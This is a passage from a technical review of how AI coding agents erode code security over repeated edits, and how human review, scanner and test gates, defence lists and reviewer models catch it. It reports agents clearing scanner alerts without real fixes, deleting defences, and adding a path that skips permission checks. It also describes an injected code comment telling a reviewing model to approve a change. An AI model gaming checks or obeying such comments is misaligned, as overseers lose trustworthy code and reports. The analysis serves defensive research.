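Shukla and colleagues' rule resets the count of iterations after each human review, as if the chain were starting again from secure code. But if the reviewer misses a flaw, the next chain starts with that flaw in it. A simple invented model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent adds one flaw between each review and the next, and a reviewer finds any flaw they look at with probability d and fixes it. If reviewers only read what has changed since the last review, each flaw gets a single chance of discovery:

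**Flaws left after n reviews** = n × (1 − d)

If they always compare the program with the same trusted version, a flaw they missed stays in the comparison and gets another chance each time:

**Flaws left after n reviews** = (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ⁿ

The next table uses the average detection rates from the 2022 experiment and ten reviews.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | Flaws left, reading recent changes only | Flaws left, comparing with a fixed trusted version |
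|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 12% | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| Asked to focus on security | 54% | 4.6 | 0.9 |

When reviewers read only the recent changes, the number of flaws keeps growing unless they find every one. When they compare the code with a fixed trusted version, the number levels off, at about 0.9 flaws for reviewers who focus on security.

The last column is too optimistic because it assumes a second look is as likely to succeed as the first. In the 2021 experiment, only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the negative numbers found the problem on a second look, even though they now knew a vulnerability existed. Someone who doesn't recognise a type of flaw will probably miss it every time, so a different reviewer may help more than another review by the same person. The comparison also gets longer with each round, which would lower the detection rate further.

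Still, based on the model, the limit of three iterations between reviews may matter less than what reviewers look for and which version they compare the code with.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

People often review agents' work as pull requests on GitHub. Researchers have studied tens of thousands of these, but the recorded comments and approvals don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

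*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Agents' pull requests also merged several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to contradict the finding on comments, since pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than people's. Both can be true if half of the agents' pull requests receive no comments and some of the others receive many.

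Many of the comments also come from software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at projects that receive pull requests from both people and agents. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Of these reviews, 58% involved only AI agents, 34% involved both people and agents, and 8% involved only people. This means a person took part in a recorded review of about 30% of the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to make a change. Some people may have read the code without commenting, so the share with human review is probably higher.

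It is also unclear who counts as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is only a tool. For catching drift, treating the agent as a tool seems more realistic, because a developer who asked for faster code, for example, is likely to check the speed first.

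In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was to improve security, out of 33,596 by five agents. They compared the closed ones with the agents' other closed pull requests and with security-related pull requests that people had written in the same projects.

| Pull requests | Number | Merged | Median time to close |
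|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, security-related | 1,130 | 61.5% | 3.92 hours |
| Agents, other | 30,154 | 77.3% | 0.11 hours |
| People, security-related | 634 | 79.2% | 7.00 hours |

The agents' security-related changes also received more comments than their other changes (2.5 versus 1.0 on average). Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more cautious about agents' security-related changes. But size explains much of the difference. Reviewers merged about 85% of pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions, whether or not the changes concerned security. Among those with long descriptions, reviewers merged 53% of the security-related changes and 60% of the others.

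The median of 0.11 hours, or about seven minutes, mostly reflects one agent. Codex produced about two thirds of the pull requests in the dataset, and half of its ordinary ones closed within about a minute. Even its security-related ones had a median of four minutes. Codex users may have read the code before opening the pull request, so this doesn't prove that they skipped review. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, notes that a pull request can be opened before it is ready for review, so a long time may include work on the code itself.

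A better test of review is whether it keeps flawed changes out. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used different criteria to select 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the proposed change, and 104 changes introduced at least one new finding. The most common were inefficient regular expressions (which an attacker can use to overload a program), command injection and path traversal.

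The percentages for each agent imply that about 51 of the 354 merged pull requests (14%) and about 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%) had a new Semgrep finding. These shares are practically the same, but the rejected group's should have been much higher if reviewers had been filtering out the flaws that Semgrep detects. Reviewers often rejected changes for other reasons, such as missing tests, or closed them after inactivity.

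Some findings in the 51 merged changes were probably false alarms, and reviewers may have prevented flaws that Semgrep can't detect. The data also end in August 2025, so the agents were much weaker than current ones. But these changes were meant to improve security, so reviewers had good reason to think about it. The result supports Shukla and colleagues' advice to run static analysers alongside human review.

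### The case against mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argues that requiring people to review all agent-written code is a dead end. The paper relies on earlier studies and presents no new experiment.

He first argues that such review offers no real assurance. An agent can write hundreds of lines that look correct but contain subtle errors that are hard to find by reading a diff. They only show up when someone runs the full set of tests or traces how data moves through the program. That takes a lot of effort, so the reviewer approves the change because it looks right and the tests pass.

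Monperrus also argues that human review can't keep pace, because agents let each developer produce more changes but reviewers can't read any faster. As the queue grows, reviewers have less time for each change, which makes the review even weaker. He would instead have an independent agent review each change, and call in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a defined risk threshold.

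His evidence for the first argument is thin. To support the claim that reviews of agents' code become a formality, he cites a 2015 article about code review at Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. The detection experiments support him better, since reviewers without special instructions found only 12% of the flaws in one of them. But a single request to focus on security raised that to 54%, so teams could greatly improve a weak review process instead of abolishing it.

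The second argument is more convincing. Shukla and colleagues themselves worry that the volume of changes could overwhelm reviewers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that merge times are getting longer for both agents' and people's pull requests. A growing review queue would cause this, although there could be other reasons.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see the same difficulty but draw the opposite conclusion. They found that agents' solutions to a set of real software problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder for people to check. They want agent developers to make the output easier to verify so that people can stay involved. They also point out that tests aren't independent evidence when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. This is also a problem for Monperrus's proposal, which relies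 partly on tests.

Monperrus considers the objection that a writer and a reviewer built on the same family of models may share blind spots, so the reviewer could miss the flaws the writer tends to produce. In response, he suggests using advanced models that specialise in security, which he says can outperform traditional static analysers at finding vulnerabilities. For missed defects in general, he proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a change goes through.

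The first answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a reviewer can be good on average and still miss the same flaws as the writer. Suppose a reviewer model finds 80% of the flaws in a benchmark of human-written code. If an agent leaves 100 flaws in a project and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer should miss about 20. If the models tend to miss the same flaws, the reviewer might miss 60, and nobody could tell that from the benchmark score. Using different models is a better answer, if somebody measures how much their mistakes overlap.

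The overlap is probably incomplete, because the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments could often, when asked, identify a flaw they had just written.

Monperrus also concedes that reviewer agents create a new risk. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing model to approve the change. A human reviewer would find such a comment suspicious, but there is no complete way to defend a model against it.

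He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility. He would also keep human oversight of changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. He considers an agent's approval sufficient for everything else, including small features, bug fixes and code reorganisation.

These exceptions suit single changes but are poorly suited to drift, which can come from the routine work he would leave to agents. In the customer orders example, the agent simplified a query, moved a check and added support for a new kind of customer code. None of these changes would look high-risk on its own, so a threshold applied to each one separately might never trigger human review. A threshold based on the trusted version could work better, for instance one that requires human approval whenever any of that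 version's protections has moved or disappeared.

Under Shukla and colleagues' limit, a person would review the code after the third edit at the latest. A reviewer who saw only the latest diff would probably approve it, because the customer codes now contain letters and the number check has to be removed.

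## Gates built on static analysers and tests

An automated gate can check every edit, so a review queue doesn't build up. But it can only reject edits that its scanner flags or that fail its tests, and when an edit deletes a defence, the scanner often reports nothing and the tests still pass.

### How a basic gate works

The gates that Chen and colleagues tested are variations on one loop:

1. The gate scans the current program and records the number of findings.
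2. The agent makes the requested edit and returns a candidate.
3. The gate scans the candidate and runs the project's tests on it.
4. If every test passes and the number of findings hasn't risen, the candidate becomes the current program.
5. Otherwise, the gate sends the agent a report of the failed tests or new findings, and the agent tries again.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, the gate discards the edit and keeps the old version.

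An accepted edit can't raise the number of findings, and a rejected edit changes nothing. The final program therefore can't have more findings than the original:

V(Pₙ) ≤ V(Pₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ V(P₀)

This guarantee holds for any model and any series of requests. But V is only the number of findings, so the guarantee doesn't cover flaws that the scanner can't detect.

A gate that limits the total number of findings can miss even flaws that the scanner detects, because one edit can remove a finding and add another. Suppose a program uses MD5, an outdated hash, only to name temporary files. This is harmless, but the scanner reports it. An agent then replaces MD5 and, in the same edit, passes a user's text to the system shell, which is dangerous. The scanner still reports one finding, so the gate accepts the edit. A gate could compare individual findings instead of totals, but it would have to recognise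 an old finding after an edit has moved or rewritten the line.

Combining security with other goals in one score weakens the guarantee further. The gate in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) adds up security findings from Bandit and warnings from Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style. A low-severity security finding carries a penalty of 10 points, and a style warning carries a penalty of 3. An edit that fixes four style warnings and adds a low-severity security finding improves the score by 2 points, so the gate accepts it.

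### Scanning and testing GPT-5-Nano's edits

Chen and colleagues compared several defences on GPT-5-Nano, running 96 chains of ten iterations for each. As before, Semgrep counted critical and high-severity findings, and Claude Opus 4.5 counted latent security issues. Claude's review did not affect what the gates accepted.

| Defence | Chains with more Semgrep findings | Chains with more latent issues | Lines added and deleted |
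|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scan gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scan and test gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |

The zeros were inevitable because Semgrep both enforced the gate and counted the findings. The scan gate blocked increases in findings but allowed decreases, so the average number fell by 0.12 per chain, compared with a rise of 0.12 without protection.

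The test gate made almost no difference to the Semgrep results. With it, 10 chains got worse, compared with 11 without protection. But it reduced the amount of changed code by more than 40%, presumably by rejecting many edits.

None of the three gates had a lower rate of latent degradation than no protection. With the scan gate, about one chain in five passed every scan but ended with more latent issues than it started with.

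Gates can also block a lot of work. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues tested their system's gate without its semantic anchors, the recorded protections that later versions must keep. The gate rejected 41.67% of candidates, and only 72.38% of the requested changes went through. Without protection, only 3.8% of iterations raised the number of serious findings, so most rejections probably came from failed tests or the system's limit on edit size. Only 20.83% of the rejected edits led to a successful retry. No whole number of the main experiment's 960 iterations gives 72.38%, so this experiment was probably smaller.

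### Three edits that the scanner missed

Chen and colleagues describe three harmful edits that produced no new Semgrep findings, and they confirmed each one by hand. One is the deletion of `validate_user_input`, described in the first section. Scanners mostly detect dangerous code, and this edit only removed safe code. To catch it, a rule would have to encode that the function used to exist and why it mattered.

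In another case, the request was to optimise performance. The model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently ignores errors. Chen and colleagues point out that this hides problems from whoever runs the program, but it can do more damage if the error was itself a defence. In this invented example, a program runs commands that arrive in signed messages:

```python
try:
    check_signature(message)
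except BadSignature:
    log_attack(message)
    raise
run(message)
```

After the edit, it looks like this:

```python
try:
    check_signature(message)
except Exception:
    pass
run(message)
```

The program still checks the signature, but it now runs forged messages too. Every test that uses a genuine message still passes. Some scanners have a rule for empty error handlers, but Bandit rates them as low severity, so a gate that counts only serious findings would still accept the edit.

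In the remaining case, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a path through the program that skips the permission checks. The old checks were all still there, and the existing tests couldn't cover the new path because they were written before it. As *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* notes, pattern-based rules can't detect missing authorisation checks. A function without a permission check may be correct, depending on who is supposed to use it.

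This is probably the most serious of the three, because an attacker who finds the shortcut may face no other defence. A person would also be more likely to question this one than the other two, because the word "shortcut" in the request is a warning.

### Whether scanning made matters worse

Chen and colleagues conclude that the scan gate increased latent degradation from 12.5% of chains to 20.8%. They suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger changes. Kadam repeats their conclusion about the increase as a finding.

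The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96 in each set. A simple test that treats the two sets as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about one experiment in eight if the gate had no effect on latent issues.

A paired test would be better, because each chain under the gate has a counterpart with the same program and prompt. Its result depends on how many chains got worse in both conditions, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The p-value would be about 0.008 if all 12 chains that got worse without the gate also got worse with it, and about 0.22 if none of them did. Complete overlap seems unlikely, since the model can write different code from the same prompt.

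The explanation doesn't fit the amount of changed code either. The chains with the scan gate contain about 1% fewer added and deleted lines, but they should contain more if the model had attempted larger changes.

The best argument that the gates do real harm is that the scan gate and the test gate both had higher latent rates than all three methods without a gate. But the gate that combined scanning and testing had a rate of 12.5%, the same as no protection. If each check alone makes the model's edits worse, it is hard to see why using both would remove the effect. The reviewer model's mistakes also add noise.

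The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a scan gate doesn't prevent latent losses, but only weak evidence that it causes them. The result doesn't justify switching off a scanner, but it is a reason not to count a clean scan as a security review, particularly if the scan replaces a person who used to read the code.

### How many flaws analysers find

A gate can miss ordinary flaws as well as deleted defences. Human reviewers found the targeted weakness in 39% of the 1,080 GPT-4o programs in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. The table compares the two analysers' results with the reviewers' judgements.

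| Tool | Share of vulnerable programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep flagged about as many programs as the reviewers did (40% against 39%), but nearly half of those it flagged were secure, and it caught only 54% of the vulnerable ones. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and both tools caught 30%. A gate that rejects code when either tool flags it would therefore catch 58%, only four points more than Semgrep alone.

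The paper reports that Semgrep's verdicts matched the human ones in 65% of cases and CodeQL's in 61%. The figures in the table imply about 63% and 68%, so there may be an error. None of these rates is impressive, since a tool that called every program secure would be right 61% of the time.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, from November 2026, shows how much the results depend on the task. The researchers used Semgrep and Bandit on programs by three models and judged security separately. They used security tests for SecEvalPlus (140 short tasks), live attacks for 84 web applications from the BaxBench benchmark, and a language model as judge for RiskyPy (73 tasks). The table shows results only for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the newest and strongest of the three models.

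| Benchmark | Programs that were insecure | Share of insecure programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the insecure programs written by each of the three models. A gate using these tools would therefore accept nearly all of the insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no recognisable pattern in the code.

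The 93.8% on RiskyPy is much higher, but the tasks in that benchmark were chosen because their solutions trigger alerts. The analysers flagged 89.6% of all the working programs there, secure or not. On BaxBench, a flagged program was slightly less likely to be insecure than the average program.

All these figures are for complete programs, while a gate compares two versions of the same program. A false alarm that appears in both versions does not count against the edit, so a gate may reject fewer good edits than the tables suggest. Comparing versions does not help the gate catch flaws that the analyser misses.

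*Beyond Static Guarantees* calls this gap "static-pass dynamic-fail": a program passes a combined Bandit and Semgrep gate, but a real exploit still works against it. Its proposed system scans the code, has a language model look for likely weaknesses, and then attacks the program in an isolated environment. The last stage attacks only selected candidates because trying every exploit would take too many resources.

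### Fixing the alert or fixing the flaw

When a gate rejects an edit, its report becomes the agent's next instruction. Blyth and colleagues tested such a gate on 470 Python tasks with GPT-4o. In each round, the model tried to fix some of the current findings. The gate kept the new version only if its score was at least as good. With two findings per round, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.05% to 13.41% over ten rounds, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

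About 5% of the rounds introduced new security findings, even though the model was supposed to be fixing existing ones. This is a good reason to check every revision instead of assuming that a repair is an improvement.

One of the paper's own examples shows how an alert can disappear without a proper repair. Bandit had warned about SQL injection in a function that counts the rows of a table. GPT-4o replaced the table's name with a placeholder:

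```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Blyth and colleagues count this as a successful fix, but the query fails every time because databases accept placeholders for values and not for table names. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns nothing. A test that calls the function would reveal the problem, but when two versions both fail the tests, their gate ranks them by their findings alone. More than half of the programs were still failing after ten rounds.

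*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* measured this difference between clearing alerts and improving security by testing four ways of giving alerts to a model. In two of them, a program runs Semgrep after each line the model writes, removes any flagged code and tells the model what to avoid, either in the prompt (a method called Steering) or in a code comment. The other two use a method called FDSP to repair the finished program, one with Bandit's report and the other with Semgrep's.

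Testing four methods with three models on RiskyPy gives twelve comparisons with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all twelve, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. When the model judge assessed security instead, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two comparisons and fell in seven.

The judge is imperfect, so it may have missed some small gains. Two human experts agreed on only 33 of 50 programs from the same experiment, and the judge's verdicts matched each expert's on about 37. But this noise can't explain why the alerts showed large, consistent improvements while the judge so often showed none.

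Both significant gains came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The next table shows its results on RiskyPy and includes Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. Costs are given as multiples of the unguided version's cost.

| Method | Working | Working and secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 9.6 |
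| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 18.0 |

Steering gave most of the benefit of FDSP for less than a fifth of the tokens. It took longer, though, because running Semgrep after every line is slow compared with generating code with a fast model. Generating a program without guidance took 2 seconds, and even the slower methods took less than a minute.

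Self-Refine improved security almost as much as the two methods that used alerts. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the model another attempt, regardless of the alerts. Every method also broke some programs that would otherwise have worked. A test gate could reject the broken versions, but the developer would then be left with the earlier, possibly insecure ones.

The benefit depended on the type of repair. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did well at swapping an unsafe XML parser for a safe one and at replacing `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Two older Qwen2.5 models often broke the program when they tried to remove `eval`, because removing it means restructuring the code around it. The researchers recommend passing the model only those alerts that have a clear, local fix.

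Kadam found a similar gap between scanner findings and security in an October 2026 experiment with newer models. The model received up to three findings per round, and the system kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the number of findings. For three open models, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, the share of programs with a security finding fell from 45–49% to 15–16%. On BaxBench, the share of applications that worked and withstood attacks rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Generating four solutions and choosing the best one with tests and a scanner raised that share slightly more, by about 7 to 8 points, with the same number of model calls.

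Kadam's results for Claude Opus 5.5 need more caution. The share of its programs with a security finding fell from 42.67% to 13.79%, but Blyth and colleagues had already published the same two numbers for GPT-4o, in the version of their experiment with three findings per round. Kadam also reports that 86.99% of Claude Opus 5.5's programs started with maintainability problems, which matches Blyth and colleagues' starting figure for style problems. The two studies used different models and scanners, so three matches to two decimals are very unlikely to be a coincidence. A copying error is the most likely explanation, and it makes Kadam's other results somewhat less trustworthy.

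### When an alert contradicts the task

Models tend to act on false alarms, whereas developers often ignore them, which at least leaves working code alone. For example, the web applications in BaxBench must accept connections from other machines, so the task requires the server to listen on `0.0.0.0`. Semgrep has a rule that flags this setting because it can expose a program that should be private.

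With Steering, the models had instructions to follow an alert only if it didn't conflict with the task. They still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the alert appeared and the unguided program had worked. Without that setting, a server usually accepts connections only from its own machine, so people on other machines can't use the application.

A team might not notice until it deploys the application, because tests that run on the same machine can still reach the server. The change can also look like a security improvement. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Some applications resisted the attacks only because the attacks couldn't connect to them. The share that both worked and resisted the attacks fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

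This obedience isn't universal. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to user-supplied web addresses, which many RiskyPy tasks require, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged requests about half the time. But telling the model to ignore conflicting alerts isn't reliable enough, and the researchers advise filtering such alerts out before they reach the model.

A basic gate rejects any edit that adds a finding. If a developer asks for a feature that the scanner always flags, every correct version fails. The agent then has to give up or find a way to avoid the alert, and neither gives the developer what they asked for. A gate therefore needs a list of accepted exceptions, and someone has to decide what goes on it.

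### Adding attacks to the tests

A security test avoids some of these problems because it checks whether an attack works, whatever the code looks like. A test that sends `../../etc/passwd` to `read_report` would reject the simplified version from the first section. It would still catch the same flaw after any number of edits, even if an agent had moved or rewritten the function.

Functional tests offer little of this protection. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that, in one setup, GPT-5.4 running in the coding agent OpenCode passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the 186 SusVibes tasks but the security tests on only 28.49%. At least 120 of its changes therefore passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and a gate built on the functional tests would have accepted all of them.

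The paper proposes FALCON, a gate that attacks the functions changed by an edit before accepting the edit. If an attack succeeds, the agent receives the attack input and the resulting failure, then tries to repair the code, for up to five rounds. FALCON improved security in every reported combination of agent and model while largely preserving the code's functionality. But the same model writes the code, attacks it and checks the results, so a type of attack that the model misses could get through all three steps.

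A successful attack gives the agent something specific to fix, while a scanner's alert may be a false alarm. But the gate covers only the attacks that a person or model has included. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models given the results of security tests could repair some of the failures. No amount of feedback helped with behaviour that the visible tests didn't expose. The repairs also sometimes improved security but weakened function, or the reverse, so a gate with attack tests also needs ordinary functional tests.

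Writing such tests is harder for a whole application than for a single function. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, describes exploit tests for applications as resource-intensive, dependent on stored data and tied to a particular framework. To test the administrator shortcut, for instance, someone would have to start the server, create an ordinary user and an administrator, log in as the ordinary user and call the new path. They would also have to know the path exists, so each new feature needs new attack tests before the gate can protect it.

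## Gates that protect existing defences or use a second model

A gate with a list of a program's defences can reject an edit that deletes one, even when the scanner reports nothing and every test passes. Chen and colleagues built such a gate, called SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. Other researchers use a second model to review the code. This requires no list, but the model's verdict on the same flaw may change from one edit to the next.

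### Making a list of defences

Chen and colleagues call each defence on the list a semantic anchor. Their system finds anchors in four ways:

| Method | What the system looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Functions whose names suggest a security role | `validate_user_input` |
| Data flow | Functions between a user's input and a dangerous operation | `isSafePath`, called before opening a file |
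| Patterns | Lines that often belong to a defence | A line that raises a permission error |
| Rules | Requirements for a whole type of program | Every database query must be parameterised |

The data-flow search starts at dangerous operations, such as running a query or opening a file, and works back towards the user's input. A function along the way is a likely anchor if it contains a condition or raises an error, and the data it receives also affects the dangerous operation. This can catch defences with unusual names.

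For each request, the system then does the following:

1. It searches the current program for anchors.
2. It gives the model the request, the anchors and any lessons from earlier failures, and the model writes an edit.
3. It runs the project's tests on the edited program.
4. It scans the program and compares the number of critical and high-severity findings with the previous version.
5. It compares the size of the edit with a fixed limit.
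6. It checks that the anchors are still there.
7. If the edit passes all four checks, it becomes the current program. Otherwise, the model receives a failure report and tries again.
8. After a set number of failures, the system keeps the old program and moves on to the next request.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS is named after counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), an older way of generating programs from a formal specification. In CEGIS, a verifier finds an input on which a candidate program fails, and the generator uses that input to rule out other candidates. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS keeps this loop but replaces the formal verifier with tests, a scanner and anchor checks, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is secure.

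### One edit through four checks

In the first section, a model asked to simplify a program deleted `validate_user_input`. An invented version of that program might look like this:

```python
def validate_user_input(name):
    if not re.fullmatch("[A-Za-z ]{1,50}", name):
        raise ValueError("invalid name")
    return name

def find_user(name):
    name = validate_user_input(name)
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
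```

The model returns only this:

```python
def find_user(name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests | Pass, because they only look up ordinary names |
| Scanner | Pass, with no serious findings before or after |
| Size | Pass, with five lines deleted and none added |
| Anchors | Fail, because `validate_user_input` is missing |

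The gate immediately rejects an edit that removes a critical anchor. If the edit removes a high-priority anchor, the model gets another attempt and might simplify a different part of the program. A missing medium- or low-priority anchor only triggers a warning.

The gate might miss an edit in which the model keeps the function but deletes the line that calls it. An anchor that records only the function's name and parameters would still match, although the check no longer runs. The next search would also find the function by its name, so the gate would go on protecting unused code. To catch this, a gate could repeat the data-flow search on the edited program and see whether the function still lies between the input and the query.

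The scanner check can also reject harmless edits, because it compares the scanner's risk score per thousand lines as well as the number of findings. If a 124-line program has an old finding with a risk score of 10, its score per thousand lines is 80.6. Deleting five unused lines raises this to 84.0, although the program is no more dangerous. The check needs enough tolerance to allow such rises.

### Fewer lost defences, fewer finished tasks

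Chen and colleagues tested the system on GPT-5-Nano with the same 96 chains they used for the simpler gates. They again used Claude Opus 4.5 to count latent security issues.

| Defence | Chains with more latent issues | Average change in latent issues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | +0.19 |
| Scan gate | 20.8% | +0.38 |
| Scan and test gate | 12.5% | +0.17 |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 2.1% | −0.35 |

The reduction from 20.8% to 2.1% in the paper's conclusion uses the scan gate as its baseline. Compared with no protection, the share fell from 12.5% to 2.1%, or from 12 chains to 2. If the two sets of chains are treated as independent, a difference this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The study's evidence for the claim that scanning makes latent losses worse is much weaker.

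The scan and test gate had six times as many chains with new latent issues as the system, even though the system's chains contained more added and deleted lines (58,216 compared with 39,590). The system therefore did not achieve its result simply by blocking changes.

It did block a lot of work, though. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one added:

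| Version | Chains with more serious Semgrep findings | Candidates rejected | Tasks completed | Rejected edits repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Anchors shown to the model, no gate | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Gate without anchors | 0% | 41.7% | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| Gate with anchors, no lessons from failures | 0% | 52.1% | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| Full system | 0% | 38.9% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

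Adding anchors to the gate raised the rejection rate by about ten percentage points and lowered the completion rate by six. Some of the extra rejections presumably stopped real losses, and others may have blocked good edits.

The lessons from failed edits more than made up for this. The system records why each edit failed and turns repeated failures into advice, such as using parameterised queries instead of joining text. With this advice, the model repaired more than half of its rejected edits, but the full system still left nearly one request in four unfinished.

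The version without a gate gave the model only a list of what to preserve, and the share of chains with more serious findings fell from 11.5% to 2.5%. This comes close to a direct test of whether models delete defences because nobody tells them not to. If this result holds, much of the benefit might come from a list that a developer could put in the prompt.

But the two figures probably come from different sets of runs. The completion rates in this experiment all fit 210 iterations, which would be 21 chains, while the unprotected rate matches the main experiment's 96 chains. The 2.5% rate in the table isn't possible with 21 chains either, so even the table's own rows may not be comparable.

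Chen and colleagues don't report latent issues for the partial versions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop to 2.1% comes from the anchors. The anchors are the most likely cause, since the scan and test gate left the rate at 12.5%, but SCAFFOLD-CEGIS also adds a size limit and lessons from failures.

### Anchors outside the test programs

The test suited this approach because each of its 24 programs started with complete defences. Chen and colleagues' rule library also covers types of program in the test, such as those that query databases or handle file paths. The system can't anchor a defence it doesn't find, and in an ordinary application the defences may be spread over many files, with some depending on settings outside the code.

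The 2.1% also depends on the judgement of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have missed subtle losses, especially if the defensive code was still in the file but no longer worked. Chen and colleagues confirmed three losses by hand as examples of what Semgrep misses, but those three cases don't show how accurate the model was overall.

Anchors can also block a good redesign. If a developer moves all reports from a folder into a database, where each has a number, users no longer supply paths and the program no longer needs `isSafePath`. A gate with that function on its list would still reject a change that removes it.

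SCAFFOLD-CEGIS has a procedure for moving an anchor to new code. The gate checks that the replacement follows the same security rules, covers everything the old defence covered and works with the rest of the program. For critical anchors, the procedure also requires evidence that the old and new code are equivalent, or an extra security review. The procedure suits a function that an agent has renamed or rewritten. In the reports example, the new design has no replacement function, so a developer would have to overrule the gate, which the system doesn't yet allow.

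A gate could instead check a property of the program, which can survive a redesign better than a function's name. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software for which an agent writes both the code and formal statements about it. A tool called GNATprove then tries to prove those statements for every possible input. Proof rules out whole types of error, but the method also uses ordinary tests, trials against other implementations and timing checks, because no single check covers everything. Somebody also has to make sure that the agent doesn't pass by weakening the statements.

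### A fresh session or another model

A reviewer model can catch the loss of a defence that no list covers. The agent that wrote the code may be a poor reviewer, because its conversation still contains the reasoning behind any mistake. A fresh session removes that history. A different model may also have different habits and notice errors that the original agent tends to miss. Agents can often identify their own flaws when asked, but an agent reviewing its own code may repeat the same wrong assumption.

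*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested how much a fresh session helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. The final programs were correct in all 15 runs. The study also included 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one small edit that broke a requirement but passed a basic set of tests. These faults resemble drift, where a later edit breaks something that used to work.

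| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that built the service | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The builder's tests had gaps even where its code was right. For example, its programs correctly tied payment-retry keys and page markers to a user's account, but its tests never caught faulty versions that tied them to a login session instead. The fresh session's tests caught those versions in 6 of 10 attempts. An agent that later broke this part of the program would still pass the builder's tests.

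Changing the model didn't help here. GPT-5.5 may just have been weaker at this task, and the fresh Claude session had already found nearly all the faults. The fresh session had an advantage in only two of the three services. In the third, both sets of Claude tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults.

When Sion and April used the fresh session's tests as a gate, it blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. A bug in their testing software caused six of these blocks, which leaves 8 of 15. Only 0.7% of the tests required incorrect behaviour, but when every test must pass, one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. If errors were independent, a gate with 100 such tests would block about half of all correct programs (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

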